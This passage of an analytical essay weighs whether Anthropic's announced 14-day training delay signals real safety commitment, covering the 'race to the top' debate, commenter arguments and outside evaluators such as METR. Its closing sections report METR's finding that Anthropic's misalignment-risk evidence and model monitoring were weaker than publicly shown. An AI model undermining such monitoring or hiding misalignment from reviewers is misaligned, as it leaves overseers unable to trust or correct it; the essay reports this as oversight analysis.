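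The 14-day wait addresses that complaint directly. A commercial developer would have made some such concession to avoid losing researchers and recruits, and would have preferred one that did little harm to its business. Two weeks is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Transferring senior staff looks like more than a company would need to do for appearances, at least if the transfer lasts.

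Politicians were another audience for the delay. Democrats had won sweeping victories in the November elections, and AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) noted that tougher restrictions on AI could follow. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Heather A. Cam worried that the announcement was a "fake out" because the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took office.

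Amodei used the essay to propose a federal law, and a company is more persuasive when it already follows part of what it proposes. Anthropic would also lose less by being careful if the law slowed its rivals too. But some of what he asked for would be inconvenient for Anthropic. In October, critics had complained that a bill Anthropic had drafted would override stronger state laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quoted him as now saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas".

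The rumours about encryption suggest that Anthropic may also have delayed the release to protect its model weights. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the same post, argued that advances in hacking and cryptography had made it more important to stop China from stealing model weights. A company whose models can find flaws in encryption has good reason to guard their weights even if it cares only about money, because a theft could bring lawsuits and government intervention. If Anthropic was considering this risk in November, the delay reveals more about how dangerous its models had become than about how much profit it would give up for safety.

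### The race to the top

Critics often ask why Anthropic builds AI if it is so worried about it. Amodei answers with the "race to the top", his belief that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors a commercial reason to copy them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admitted "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the company in the lead, but staying there also speeds up the field.

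Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore encourages others to run two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considered this a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards were "woefully inadequate". He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading. He liked the recruitment story but objected that candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hire people who care about it. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

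RogerDearnaley defended the strategy with arithmetic. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it first and 60% if somebody else does. Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone, assuming that this would not change how the others behave. If Anthropic's absence relieved enough pressure on them to raise the 60% above 80%, it should stop.

Lifland and his colleagues saw an alternative to racing or stopping alone. They wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. They thought that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei maintains that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

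If the race to the top succeeds, outsiders will learn less about developers' priorities from their safety practices. Amodei wants commercial developers to copy Anthropic, and once they all delay risky training runs, outsiders will no longer be able to tell which of them would delay without the commercial reward. Most people would probably accept that loss in return for every company being careful. But they would have to keep the reward in place, because commercial developers would stop delaying once delays were no longer profitable.

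### Whether outsiders could check the reason

Archimedes, a third commenter, asked whether anyone could know that the delay was not "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. Others thought a fake unlikely. One expected a whistleblower to expose it, and another thought Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for very little, at least until the last few months before superintelligence.

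An independent check could make a delay much more informative. Suppose 60% of committed developers and 20% of commercial ones would postpone a training run in Anthropic's position. Suppose another 5% of committed developers and 40% of commercial ones would have no run to postpone, but would describe an ordinary gap between runs as a safety delay. Outsiders who start out 50% confident that a developer is committed should become 52% confident if they hear only its announcement, and 75% confident if somebody reliable also confirms that the run was ready to start.

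After Amodei promised in September to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with much the same access as employees, Anthropic brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and reviews developers' safety claims. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and Accenture is a large consulting firm. With enough access, they could find out when the run was supposed to start, what the chips did instead, and whether researchers really wait 14 days before using a new model. They could also read what managers wrote to each other about the delay, although even honest documents may not reveal every motive.

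Anthropic chose these evaluators and gives them access voluntarily. Johnson named them but did not report who pays them. METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models. Accenture sells its services to businesses, so it has more reason to keep a client happy. In the Gujarat audit experiment, factories could no longer choose their auditor, and a central fund paid the fee. Amodei's proposed law would move partway toward that arrangement by having government agencies test models themselves or license others to do it. A developer could still pick the most lenient licensed tester unless the agency assigned one.

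So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. On 20 October it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

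This makes Amodei's stated reason for the delay more plausible. If the risk was low mostly because the models had limited abilities, a more capable model would need better protection. It also makes the delay look less purely voluntary, because Anthropic announced it less than six weeks after an outside reviewer had criticised its evidence, and many commercial developers would have wanted to be seen responding to that criticism.

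METR also saw examples that the public version leaves out, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Amodei had acknowledged this limitation of the company's reports in September, writing "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," a passage that Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Because Anthropic gave METR access, the public learned that the evidence it had seen was too favourable. But the public still cannot see the examples, so it has to trust METR's judgement of how much weaker the monitoring is.
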